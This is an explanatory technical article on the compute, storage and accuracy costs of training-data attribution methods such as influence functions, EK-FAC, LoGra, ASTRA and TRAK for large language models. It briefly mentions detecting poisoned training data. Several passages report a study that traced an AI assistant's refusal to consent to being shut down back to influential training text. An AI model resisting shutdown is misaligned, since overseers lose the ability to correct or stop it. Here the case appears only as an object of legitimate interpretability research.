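# Compute and storage costs of training-data attribution for frontier language models

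## What training-data attribution computes and where the costs arise

Training-data attribution estimates how much each example in a model's training data contributed to a given output. Researchers use it to find mislabelled or poisoned data, to choose data for further training, to put a value on one contributor's text, and to see whether a model repeated a memorised passage or drew on something more general. It takes fairly little compute and storage on small models but a lot on large language models, because the leading methods process the training text a second time, store a compressed record of it, or both.

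A token is a word or a piece of a word. A language model is a function that takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every possible next token. Its parameters are the function's adjustable numbers. In a training run, software feeds text through the model, computes a loss that is higher when the model gave less probability to the actual next tokens, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this with more text until the data or the budget runs out. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during or at the end of training.

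The adjustment comes from the gradient, a list with one number per parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases, and training moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Every training example, typically a sequence of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, has its own gradient, which is its contribution to the adjustment. Ordinary training adds up the gradients in a batch without keeping the individual ones, so attribution usually has to compute them again.

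In training-data attribution, the query is the model output being investigated. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev et al., 2023) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a query and scores every training example by its importance to that output. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023), one query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down, and the task was to find the training sequences that made this reply more probable.

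### Leave-one-out retraining

The simplest way to get such a score is to delete one example, retrain the model from scratch, and compare the two models' outputs. This leave-one-out method takes one training run per example. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on English C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages and short documents. Computing leave-one-out scores for all of them would take 365 million more training runs.

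One run per deletion is not really enough, because training involves randomness, for instance in the order of the data, and this noise can hide the effect of a single example. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, on a set of 1,024 examples and measured the effect of deleting each of 50 examples, one at a time. For each of 50 random seeds, this took one run on the full data and 50 runs with one example missing, or 2,550 training runs in total.

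Retraining on random subsets and then fitting scores to the results is less wasteful, because each run provides information about many examples. But Park and colleagues estimate that it still requires training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models.

### The influence formula

An influence function replaces retraining with a calculation on the finished model. Suppose that one training example gets slightly more weight in the loss. The parameters that minimise the loss then shift slightly, and calculus gives the rate of that shift without any new training. Multiplying the shift by the query's own gradient turns it into a change in the output. In the form that Grosse and colleagues use:

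influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · (G + λI)⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is the training example, θ the trained parameters, L the loss, and f the quantity of interest, in their case the logarithm of the probability of the queried reply. G is the curvature, λ the damping term, and I the identity matrix. A positive score means that more weight on z would make the reply more probable. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the predicted change in f from adding one more copy of z, and reversing the sign of that result gives the predicted change from removing z.

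The right-hand factor, ∇L(z, θ), is the training gradient. The minus sign appears because training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to this gradient. The left-hand factor, ∇f(θ), is the query gradient, the direction the parameters would have to move to make the reply more probable. Without the middle factor, the score would be a dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It would be positive whenever the example pushes the model in a direction that favours the reply.

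The middle factor corrects that comparison for curvature, which a plain dot product ignores. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, describes how sharply the loss bends in each direction. Where the loss bends sharply, even a small shift makes the model much worse on the rest of the data, so a given push moves the parameters only a little. The same push moves them much further where the loss is nearly flat. For example, a push of size 1 moves the parameters by 0.01 in a direction with curvature 100, and by 100 in a direction with curvature 0.01.

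The formula needs damping because nearly flat directions produce very large movements, as in the example, and perfectly flat ones make the matrix impossible to invert. Adding a constant λ to the curvature in every direction fixes both problems by, in effect, penalizing movement away from the trained parameters. With λ = 1, the movements in the example become 0.0099 and 0.99.

Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) show in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that damping also works as a filter. Once the gradients are in suitable units, each direction keeps a fraction c/(c + λ) of its contribution, where c is its curvature and λ is the damping term. λ is commonly set to a tenth of the average curvature, as Li and colleagues do in their experiments with earlier methods. A direction of average curvature then keeps 91% of its contribution, and a direction with a hundredth of that curvature keeps 9%. Many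 directions therefore contribute very little, which is one reason why projection, the compression of gradients to far fewer numbers, can work.

The textbook derivation assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters. Large models don't meet this assumption, because developers stop training before the loss settles and many different parameter settings would fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore use the Gauss-Newton form of the curvature, which treats the model's outputs as if they changed linearly with the parameters and so never gives a negative value. This narrows the score's meaning to an estimate of what a small nudge would do to the finished model while its parameters stay close to their current values. Earlier work found that influence functions match real retraining poorly in neural networks, and Grosse and colleagues expect their own estimates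 to miss large reorganisations inside a model during training.

### What has to be computed, stored and read

Practitioners first multiply each query gradient by the inverse curvature, which saves a great deal of computation because there are usually far fewer queries than training examples. Each training example then needs only its own gradient and a dot product per query.

**Fitting the curvature.** For a model with n parameters, the curvature matrix has n² entries. At eight billion parameters, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ numbers, or 128 million terabytes at two bytes each, so nobody builds the matrix in full. Older methods ran an iterative solver for each query, often for thousands of steps, each taking at least as much compute as a gradient. Newer methods fit a compact approximation such as EK-FAC. Fitting it still takes a lot of compute, but they do it once per model and reuse the result for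 every query.

**Computing the training gradients.** The unit here is the FLOP, one floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token:

- 2 for the forward pass, which turns text into predictions. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token.
- 2 for the backward pass through the activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. This step finds how the loss depends on each layer's inputs, which the calculation needs before it can continue to the layer below.
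- 2 for the backward pass to the weights, which finds how the loss depends on the layer's own parameters. The result is the gradient that appears in the influence formula.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave the rule in this form, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses the factor of 6. The rule leaves out attention, the operation that combines information across tokens. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from the online guide How To Scale Your Model, attention takes as much compute as everything else only when the sequence is eight times as long as the model is wide, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of the parameters, the rule counts only those active parameters.

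Computing gradients for a whole corpus takes about as much compute as training on it once. For pretraining, Grosse and colleagues put the cost in the millions of dollars, and it would recur with every query unless queries could share the work. For fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, *Traceprop* (2026) puts the preparation at one or two extra passes over the training set, one for gradients and possibly another for curvature, and notes that this is often more than the fine-tuning itself requires.

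A training example's gradient does not depend on the query, so it can be computed once and stored. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a sample of one billion tokens, computing the gradients takes 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. An Nvidia A100 that sustains 150 trillion FLOPs a second, about half its peak, would finish in 89 hours. At the $4 an hour that Choe and colleagues quote for cloud rental, this would cost about $360.

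For a model with eight billion parameters, one raw gradient takes up 16 GB at two bytes per number. A billion tokens make about 1.95 million sequences of 512 tokens, so storing a gradient for each sequence would take about 31 petabytes. At the same paper's storage price of $0.03 per terabyte per hour, that would cost about $940 an hour, or $8.2 million a year.

Storing the gradients would not save time either. The same processor computes one of these gradients in about 0.16 seconds, so a disk would have to deliver around 100 GB a second to load them as quickly, roughly ten times the speed of a fast solid-state drive. Grosse and colleagues also concluded that, for their own models, loading gradients from disk is slower than recomputing them.

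Within one layer, an example's gradient can be stored exactly, in less space, as two smaller matrices whose product is the gradient. One holds the layer's inputs and the other holds the loss gradients at its outputs, each with one column per token. According to *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the two matrices take T × (N₁ + N₂) numbers, compared with N₁ × N₂ for the full gradient, where T is the number of tokens and N₁ and N₂ are the layer's input and output widths. For 512 tokens and a layer 4,096 wide on both sides, this reduces storage by a factor of four, which would still leave about 8 petabytes. A reusable gradient index therefore has to store gradients that have lost some information.

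Each new batch of queries requires loading all the stored gradients and computing their dot products with the query gradients. In one test by Li and colleagues, loading took 96% of the query time and arithmetic took the rest.

Which of these costs recur depends on whether one stores an index. Li and colleagues timed attribution with and without a stored index on GPT-2 small, using about 233,000 training sequences. The figures for the stored index are for its largest setting under LoGra, a projection method.

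| | Recompute gradients (EK-FAC) | Store projected gradients (LoGra) |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | once per model | once per model |
| Training gradients | again for every batch of queries | once |
| Reading from disk | little | again for every batch of queries |
| One-time preparation | 7 hours | 37 minutes |
| Each batch of 487 queries | 20 hours | 211 seconds |
| Disk space | 2.1 GiB | 575 GiB |

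On a larger model, the one-time preparation takes most of the time. Li and colleagues built a LoGra index of 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. This took 68 hours on one processor, and all but about 14 minutes went into computing and saving gradients. A batch of 1,000 queries then took 782 seconds. At that rate, answering about 313,000 queries would take as long as building the index. For a handful of queries, almost all the time goes to the gradient pass. The index is also specific to one checkpoint and one corpus, so a new version of the model needs a new index.

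### Measuring accuracy

An attribution score that takes less compute or storage is useful only if it still predicts how training data affects a model's outputs. The standard test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. The evaluator draws many random subsets of the training data, each containing, say, half of it, trains a new model on each subset, and records every model's output for a given query. The attribution method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores for the examples in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the recorded outputs, averaged over queries. A value of 1 means that the method ranked the outputs perfectly, and 0 means that its predictions were uncorrelated with them.

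On this measure, EK-FAC scored 0.39 and LoGra 0.31. Neither is close to 1, so even the slower method predicts the effect of changing the data only moderately well. Adding up scores assumes that examples do not interact, as does the influence formula, so a low LDS can reflect real interactions as well as a poor approximation of the formula.

Computing the LDS requires training many models, between 100 and 500 by Park and colleagues' estimate. Li and colleagues used 100 half-size subsets and trained five models on each to average out the noise, so the evaluation alone took about 250 times as much compute as training once on the full data. That is feasible for GPT-2 small but not for a model whose pretraining run costs millions of dollars.

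For large models, Chang and colleagues proposed the tail-patch score instead. It measures how much the probability of the queried output changes when the final checkpoint is trained for one further step on one retrieved example. The score is averaged over the ten highest-ranked examples for each query, then over all queries, so it takes ten small steps per query and no retraining. Li and colleagues changed the method by putting all the top examples into a single step and tuning the learning rate by hand, because the original training settings were impractical on their hardware. Tail-patch figures from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

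It is less certain how well the tail-patch score can stand in for the LDS. Li and colleagues computed both on GPT-2 small and found that they rose together almost linearly across the gradient-based methods. A method that ranks examples by the similarity of the model's internal representations did not fit this pattern. They think this is probably because such a method does not look for the examples that would move the parameters most. This suggests that the tail-patch score favours gradient methods to some degree, since the test is itself a gradient step. The score also doesn't cover examples further down the ranking, and it measures the effect of seeing an example once more at the end of training, which may differ from the effect of never having seen it. That the agreement with the LDS holds at 7 or 70 billion parameters is an assumption, because computing the LDS for models that large takes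 too much compute.

The length of the training run is a bigger obstacle to leave-one-out testing than the size of the model. Liu and colleagues ran leave-one-out tests on OLMo-3-7B by continuing its training for only sixteen steps, on 512 sequences of 128 tokens, and then replaying those steps for each of 50 sequences with that sequence removed. Such a test can show whether a method correctly ranks the examples from those sixteen steps, but not whether it correctly ranks examples from the earlier pretraining.

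## EK-FAC influence on models with tens of billions of parameters

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the curvature matrix in the influence formula with a few much smaller matrices for each layer, which are easy to invert. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used it to compute influence functions for language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Before then, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters.

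### How EK-FAC works

EK-FAC ignores curvature between the parameters of different layers, which leaves one block of the curvature matrix for each layer. Even one block is far too large to store. A layer with M inputs and P outputs has M × P weights. With 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, that makes 67 million weights, so the layer's block has 67 million squared, or 4.5 × 10¹⁵, entries.

K-FAC, the older method that EK-FAC refines, approximates each curvature block using two small matrices. For a single token, the gradient of a weight is the layer input it multiplies times the loss gradient at the output it feeds into. Each entry of the curvature block is the average product of two such gradients, so it involves two inputs and two output gradients. K-FAC assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of the output gradients, which lets it split each entry into the average product of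 the two inputs, stored in one matrix, and the average product of the two output gradients, stored in the other.

The computation runs as follows:

1. Software runs the model on a sample of training text and averages the products of every pair of inputs to a layer. This gives an M × M covariance matrix, A. Doing the same for the output gradients gives a P × P matrix, S. The loss in this step uses next tokens drawn at random from the model's own predictions, because the real next tokens would give a different matrix from the Gauss-Newton curvature in the formula.
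2. The software finds the eigenvectors of A and S. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. Pairing each eigenvector of A with each eigenvector of S gives M × P directions in the space of the layer's weights. K-FAC takes the curvature in each direction to be the product of the two eigenvalues.
3. EK-FAC replaces those products with measured values. In a second run over sample text, the software expresses each sequence's gradient in the new directions and averages the squares. This gives one corrected eigenvalue for each direction.
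4. To multiply a query gradient by the inverse curvature, the software arranges the gradient as a P × M table V, rotates it into the new directions, divides each entry by its eigenvalue plus the damping term, and rotates the result back.

As a formula, the last step is

Q_S · [(Q_Sᵀ · V · Q_A) ⊘ (Λ + λ)] · Q_Aᵀ

where Q_A and Q_S hold the eigenvectors, Λ is the table of corrected eigenvalues, λ is the damping term, and ⊘ means division entry by entry.

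The correction matters for language models because a sequence's gradient is a sum over its tokens. The average square of that sum would be T times the figure for one token if the T tokens' contributions were independent, and T² times if they were identical. For 512 tokens, these differ by a factor of 512. Grosse and colleagues expect the true value to vary by direction, since contributions tied to grammar may be nearly independent, while those tied to a document's topic are probably correlated. Measuring each eigenvalue on whole sequences avoids assuming how the tokens' contributions are related, but it still leaves out correlations between directions.

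Multiplying by the inverse takes four matrix multiplications per layer. For the example layer, these multiplications take about as much arithmetic as computing the gradients of 27 sequences of 512 tokens.

### Memory and fitting

Storing the two sets of eigenvectors and the corrected eigenvalues takes M² + P² + MP numbers. Relative to the layer's own M × P weights, the overhead is

M/P + P/M + 1

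The approximation stores 3 numbers per weight for a layer with as many inputs as outputs. For the example layer, which is four times wider on one side, it stores ¼ + 4 + 1 = 5.25 numbers per weight, or 352 million numbers for 67 million weights. That is a tiny fraction of the original 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, but it takes up several times as much memory as the layer itself.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) applies EK-FAC to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The method required estimating about 70 billion numbers for the smaller model and 320 billion for the larger one, roughly ten and nine times their parameter counts. At two bytes each, 320 billion numbers take up 640 GB.

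For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues saved memory by keeping only blocks along the diagonals of A and S. With four blocks, the eigenvectors take a quarter of the space, and the overhead for the example layer falls from 5.25 to about 2.1. Ruis and colleagues used two blocks for the 7-billion-parameter model and four for the larger one.

Fitting the approximation requires only a sample of the training text. Ruis and colleagues used 100,000 documents of 512 tokens, or about 51 million tokens. Using one A100 GPU and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Choe and colleagues computed the covariance matrices at 1,740 tokens a second and the corrected eigenvalues at 419. At those speeds, fitting on 51 million tokens would take about 42 hours and cost $170, and it only has to be done once per model.

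To reduce the costs further, Grosse and colleagues restricted the calculation to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token on its own, and treated attention and all other parameters as fixed. MLP layers contain most of a language model's parameters, and earlier research had located factual knowledge in them. The scores therefore omit any influence that passes through changes to the attention layers. Bao, Zhang and colleagues later compared the two kinds of layer in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) and found that MLP parameters contribute proportionally more to the estimates. They consider an MLP-only analysis a reasonable compromise for large models.

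### Accuracy and speed against an iterative solver

Before EK-FAC, the usual way to multiply a query gradient by the inverse curvature matrix was LiSSA, an iterative algorithm. Each step multiplies the current estimate by the curvature matrix of a small batch of text, without building the matrix, and uses the result to correct the estimate.

LiSSA needs many steps because the direction of highest curvature limits the step size. If the largest curvature is 100, for example, the step size has to stay below about 0.01. In a direction where curvature plus damping is 0.1, each step then removes only a thousandth of the remaining error, and after 1,000 steps more than a third of the original error is left. The whole computation has to be repeated for each query. Bao and colleagues found that neither LiSSA nor another iterative solver gave usable estimates in a practical amount of time.

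To compare the accuracy of the two methods, Grosse and colleagues needed a target. Leave-one-out retraining was too expensive, and it also differs from what the formula computes for a model whose training stopped early. They chose the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which describes how the trained parameters would respond to extra weight on one example if they had to stay close to where they are. It gives the parameters θ that minimise

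average of D(new outputs, current outputs) + ε · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θₛ‖²

D measures how far the model's outputs on the training data have moved, ε is the extra weight on the example z, and θₛ is the trained parameters. The damped influence formula is exactly the rate at which this minimum shifts as ε rises from zero. A method that approximates the inverse curvature well should therefore produce scores that correlate strongly with the PBRF.

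For small networks trained on tabular data and images, Grosse and colleagues found the minimum directly, for 500 random training examples at a time. For the 810-million-parameter language model, they approximated it with many training steps and used five queries. In every test, EK-FAC correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and both correlated better than a plain dot product of gradients. For ten queries, EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA, even including the time to fit it.

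These results support using EK-FAC to evaluate the formula, at least for models of up to 810 million parameters. Its accuracy at 52 billion parameters is extrapolated from these smaller models. Grosse and colleagues did not test how well the PBRF itself predicts what a model would have learned from different data.

The influential text changes with the size of the model, which is a good reason to study models with more than 810 million parameters. For the AI assistant's refusal to be shut down, the top 20 sequences for the smallest model shared short strings of words with the query and little else. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a passage from a novel in which a computer is reluctant to be left behind by its crew, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Analyzing only a small model would have taken less compute but missed this pattern.

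### The gradient pass that remains

EK-FAC makes the query's side of the formula fast to compute. The other side requires the gradient of every training example, and computing those over the full corpus still takes about as much compute as pretraining. Liu and colleagues reduced this compute modestly by skipping the last part of the backward pass, which combines each layer's inputs and output gradients into weight gradients. When the model's parameters are fixed, software can work from the inputs and output gradients directly. On a 410-million-parameter model, the standard pass took 7% to 19% longer than the shortened one.

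Repeating the pass is the larger problem. Using EK-FAC on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Choe and colleagues scored 12.2 pairs a second on one A100, where a pair is one training sequence and one query. They calculated that scoring 256 queries against one billion training tokens would take 11,300 A100-hours. At $4 an hour, that would cost about $45,000.

Choe and colleagues could process only four queries at a time, because each full-size query gradient takes up 16 GB, so 256 queries require 64 gradient passes over a billion tokens. Each pass works out at about 177 hours. That is twice the estimated 89 hours for a pass at half the processor's peak speed, probably because such small batches leave much of the processor idle.

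Grosse and colleagues batched queries so that many could share one pass over the training data. The software computes each training gradient once, compares it with every query gradient in memory, and discards it. They compressed the query gradients so that many would fit in memory.

The compression works because query gradients have low rank. Within each layer, a query gradient, like a training gradient, is the product of two smaller matrices with one column per token in each. The gradient of a 30-token query therefore has a rank of at most 30 and can be rebuilt from 30 pairs of columns. Multiplying by the inverse curvature can raise the rank above 30, but Grosse and colleagues found that a rank-32 approximation still caused negligible error in the final scores on the 52-billion-parameter model.

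At rank 32, a query's gradient for the example layer takes 655,000 numbers to store instead of 67 million, so hundreds of queries fit in the memory of a few full gradients. Comparing each query with the training gradients adds only about 0.3% to the arithmetic of the pass if the software works directly from the layer's inputs and output gradients, so around 300 queries would double it. If Choe and colleagues' 256 queries could share a pass, the 11,300 hours would fall to a few hundred.

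For most of their experiments, Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. One pass of that size with the 52-billion-parameter model would take roughly 3,000 A100-hours, or $12,000 at the same rental price. They also tried TF-IDF filtering, which selects candidate sequences by the words they share with the query, but this misses the more abstract matches that make the large model interesting.

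### One pass for 100 queries

Ruis and colleagues used query batching to study how language models learn to solve simple mathematical problems. They wrote 100 queries for each model: 40 reasoning questions, 40 factual questions and 20 controls that looked similar but needed neither reasoning nor recall. They took six examples from every pretraining batch, a total of 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens), and scored them against all the queries in one pass.

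Computing the document gradients took most of the time, even though there were also over 300 billion curvature numbers to estimate. An A100 running at half its peak speed would need about 200 hours for one pass over this sample with the 7-billion-parameter model and 1,000 hours with the larger one, at a cost of about $800 and $4,000 respectively. Without compression, 100 query gradients for the larger model would take up to 7 TB of memory.

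Documents that strongly influenced one problem about the slope of a line usually strongly influenced other slope problems too, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly depended on separate sets of documents. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. It almost never appeared there for reasoning questions, where the top documents often contained a worked method in formulae or code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from these documents and do not simply retrieve answers.

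The reliability of such findings depends partly on the approximations. Ruis and colleagues tested their approximations on GPT-2 small by comparing the scores with those from EK-FAC without the extra compression. Compressing the query gradients alone gave a correlation of 0.96. Also splitting the covariance matrices into two blocks lowered it to 0.95, and using four blocks lowered it to 0.93. These losses are small, but the test doesn't show whether they grow with model size.

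They also checked the scores by retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on a set of encyclopedia articles, removed 300 training documents, and fine-tuned it again. Perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well, was 23.05 after removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked most influential, 22.45 after removing those that a plain gradient dot product ranked highest, and 22.15 after removing random documents.

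A second test used a 7-billion-parameter model and 8,000 reading-comprehension examples. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly after fine-tuning without each method's highest-ranked examples.

| Examples removed | Random choice | Gradient dot product | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 55% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 49% | 50% |
| 1,500 | 56% | 44% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |

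Both gradient methods found influential examples. The curvature correction helped much less than in the perplexity test, and not at all at 1,000 examples. Ruis and colleagues think this is because the model saw the data only once, and that curvature matters more over longer training. If so, the correction should help more for pretraining than the table suggests. Testing this directly would require retraining a 7-billion-parameter model on altered pretraining data, which they considered too expensive.

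### A more exact inverse

The accuracy of EK-FAC has a ceiling. Its error comes from the independence assumptions, so fitting it on more text does not remove the error. LiSSA has no such ceiling, but takes thousands of steps. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, combined the two in a method called ASTRA. If x is the current answer and ∇f the query gradient, each step is

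x ← x − α · E⁻¹ · [(G̃ + λI) · x − ∇f]

Here α is the step size, G̃ is the curvature of a small batch of text, and E⁻¹ is the inverse from EK-FAC. The bracket is the remaining error, which is zero when x is the exact answer. Multiplying the error by E⁻¹ makes larger corrections in flat directions and smaller ones in sharp directions, so all directions converge at a similar speed. One step of size 1 from x = 0 gives the ordinary EK-FAC answer, and further steps improve on it.

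ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. It scored around 0.5 on the LDS, the test against retrained models, in many of Wang and colleagues' experiments, and averaging over several separately trained models often raised this to 0.6. The gain over EK-FAC was largest for an image classifier, where EK-FAC scored 0.25 and ASTRA with averaging scored 0.6. That classifier has a type of layer that requires additional assumptions in EK-FAC. Language models don't have this type of layer, so the gap is unlikely to be as wide for them.

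A LiSSA run that stops early only approximates the inverse. Wang and colleagues show that stopping after J steps has the same effect as adding about 1/(αJ) to the damping term, which suppresses the flattest directions. EK-FAC can therefore match a typical LiSSA run, as found earlier, and still be well short of the exact inverse.

On two image datasets, the LDS fell considerably when Wang and colleagues discarded the flat directions and kept only those of high curvature. They had set the damping very low to see this effect. Flat directions contribute less under the heavier damping common for language models, but the result is still a reason for caution about any method that compresses gradients by keeping only the sharpest directions.

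ASTRA must run its extra steps separately for each query. With batches of 32 sequences, for example, 200 steps process 6,400 sequences per query, or 640,000 for 100 queries. That is about an eighth of the 5 million sequences in Ruis and colleagues' pass. The extra compute is therefore modest when the search is large, but ASTRA doesn't reduce the pass over the training data. The largest model in ASTRA's tests was GPT-2, and computing the correct answers for it took 1,000 fine-tuning runs.

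### Tracing a fine-tuned model back to its pretraining data

The influence formula assumes a single stage of training, but people mostly use language models that developers have fine-tuned after pretraining. Grosse and colleagues took responses from a fine-tuned assistant but used models that had only been pretrained to compute the influences on them. Ruis and colleagues took the query gradients from the fine-tuned model and everything else from the pretrained one, which amounts to ignoring the curvature of fine-tuning.

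Bao and colleagues derived a formula that covers both stages. They assume that fine-tuning keeps the parameters near their pretrained values and represent this as a penalty on the distance between the two, with strength α. Up to a constant factor, the influence of a pretraining example z is then

influence(z) ∝ −∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ · (G_ft + αI)⁻¹ · (G_pt + λI)⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ_pt)

where "pt" marks the pretrained model and "ft" the fine-tuned one. From right to left, the example shifts the pretrained parameters, this shift carries over into the fine-tuned parameters, and the output changes as a result. On Bao and colleagues' own test of tracing facts to their sources, this formula did better than the single-stage one. They also applied it to dolly-v2-3b, an open instruction-following model with 3 billion parameters.

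The second curvature matrix requires another EK-FAC fit and another multiplication per query, both small compared with the gradient pass. The training gradient in the formula depends only on the pretrained model, so a developer with several fine-tuned versions of one model could serve queries about all of them with a single pass over the pretraining data. Applying the single-stage formula to the fine-tuned model is simpler but requires a new pass for every version. Bao and colleagues avoided a full pass by first selecting documents similar in meaning to the query, so their results do not cover influential documents that the filter left out.

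### Smaller factors for models up to 110 billion parameters

The largest published EK-FAC runs use a reduced form of the method. In September 2026 Liu and colleagues released dattri-LLM, a software library that can use fixed random matrices to reduce each layer's inputs and output gradients to 64 numbers each before fitting the curvature. Both covariance matrices are then 64 × 64 whatever the width of the layer. The eigenvectors and corrected eigenvalues take 12,288 numbers in total, compared with 352 million for the example layer at full size.

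Liu and colleagues compared this with two other libraries, Bergson and Kronfluence, which fit EK-FAC at full size. They ran open models from the Qwen family on four H200 processors with 141 GB of memory each. Every run scored 512 training sequences of 512 tokens against one query, or four queries for the largest models. The table gives training sequences per second and memory in GB. The memory figures come from a separate test that processed one sequence at a time.

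| Model size (parameters) | dattri-LLM, projected: speed | Memory | Bergson, full size: speed | Memory | Kronfluence, full size: speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 337 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 10.8 |
| 3 billion | 116 | 12.9 | 1 | 90.8 | 1 | 73.7 |
| 7 billion | 83.9 | 28.5 | 0.5 | 440 | out of memory | – |
| 32 billion | 16.1 | 122 | out of memory | – | out of memory | – |
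| 110 billion | 5.6 | 476 | out of memory | – | out of memory | – |

A user would gain less on a long search than the differences in speed suggest. With only 512 sequences, most of the time at full size goes into fitting the curvature, which the software does only once. When Kronfluence compared plain gradients on the 3-billion-parameter model, without any curvature, it processed 64 sequences a second. In a search over millions of sequences, the fit would add little time per sequence, and the differences in speed would shrink.

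With projected factors, computing the curvature adds little time, even in a short run. On the 110-billion-parameter model, dattri-LLM processed 6.9 sequences a second without curvature and 5.6 with EK-FAC. At the slower rate, a billion tokens would take about 97 hours on the four processors, or 390 processor-hours. Most of that time goes to the gradients, so speeding up the curvature computation could save little more.

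Memory is a firmer limit at full size. The 110-billion-parameter model has 240 large MLP matrices, each 8,192 by 49,152. Their eigenvectors and corrected eigenvalues would need 1.4 TB at two bytes per number, but the four processors have 564 GB of memory in total. More hardware can raise the limit, since Grosse and colleagues reached 52 billion parameters at full size and Ruis and colleagues reached 35 billion, both with block approximations and in-house software. Ruis and colleagues wrote their own version because the public Kronfluence code could not handle models above about 1 billion parameters.

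Full-size factors also limit how many queries fit in one pass when the software does not compress the query gradients. Liu and colleagues scored 64 queries against 512 short sequences on a single B200 processor, using dattri-LLM with and without projection. On GPT-2 small, all 64 queries fitted in memory at once, and the full-size version took 17 seconds while the projected version took 15. On OLMo-3-7B, only four queries fitted at a time, and the full-size version took 3,444 seconds while the projected version took 126.

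Rank-32 compression reduces that memory load, but the training gradients remain at full size, too large to store, so a new query after a pass has finished requires another pass. Projection removes this constraint too, because it makes each training gradient small enough to store. For the 110-billion-parameter model, a projected gradient has 64 × 64 numbers for each of 560 layers, or 4.6 MB per sequence instead of 222 GB. The gradients for a billion tokens would fit in about 9 TB. Projection does lose some accuracy. On OLMo-3-7B, the rank correlation with leave-one-out retraining was 0.30 with projection and 0.40 without.

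## Random projection and TRAK

Random projection compresses a gradient by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers. For a model with n parameters, the matrix has k rows and n columns, so the result has k numbers instead of n. The same matrix applies to every training example and query. TRAK, an attribution method published by Park and colleagues in 2023, relies on random projection, as do several later methods that store gradients.

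### Why random projection preserves inner products

Each row of the matrix turns a gradient into one number, a random weighted sum of its entries. Suppose that two gradients are a = (3, 1, 2) and b = (2, −1, 1), with a dot product of 6 − 1 + 2 = 7, and that the random weights are plus and minus signs. There are four sign patterns, not counting those that simply reverse every sign:

| Signs | Sum for a | Sum for b | Product |
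|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| + + − | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| + − + | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| + − − | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The products average 7, the true dot product. Multiplying the two sums gives matching terms, such as 3 × 2, and mismatched terms, such as 3 × (−1). Each matching term is multiplied by the same random sign twice, which leaves it unchanged, while each mismatched term is multiplied by two independent signs and averages to zero.

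With k random rows, the typical error in the estimated cosine between two gradients (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths) is about 1/√k, or 0.016 for 4,096 rows and 0.004 for 65,536. This error does not depend on the number of parameters, n, so a given k is as accurate for a billion parameters as for a thousand.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends this to a set of vectors. To keep the distance between every pair of N vectors accurate to within a fraction ε, k only needs to grow in proportion to log(N)/ε². Going from a million training examples to a billion therefore raises the required k by 50%.

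Searching for the highest scores requires more accuracy than a typical comparison, because the search picks out the largest errors. Among 365 million unrelated passages, the largest error would be about six times the typical one if the errors were independent. Some unrelated passage would then seem to have a cosine of about 0.1 at 4,096 dimensions, or 0.025 at 65,536, and could outrank a passage with a weak but real influence.

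*GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) points out that the lemma covers plain distances but does not fully guarantee that projection preserves the curvature-corrected dot products that influence functions need.

### How TRAK works

TRAK treats a neural network as a logistic regression, a simple model for which statisticians have had a fast leave-one-out formula since 1981. For a classifier, the steps are:

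1. Linearize the model. TRAK replaces the output f with a straight-line approximation around the trained parameters θ*: f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*) · (θ − θ*). The output is f = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct answer. With this choice, the training loss becomes log(1 + e^(−f)), which is the loss of a logistic regression with gradients as its inputs.
2. Compute the gradient of f for every training example and every query.
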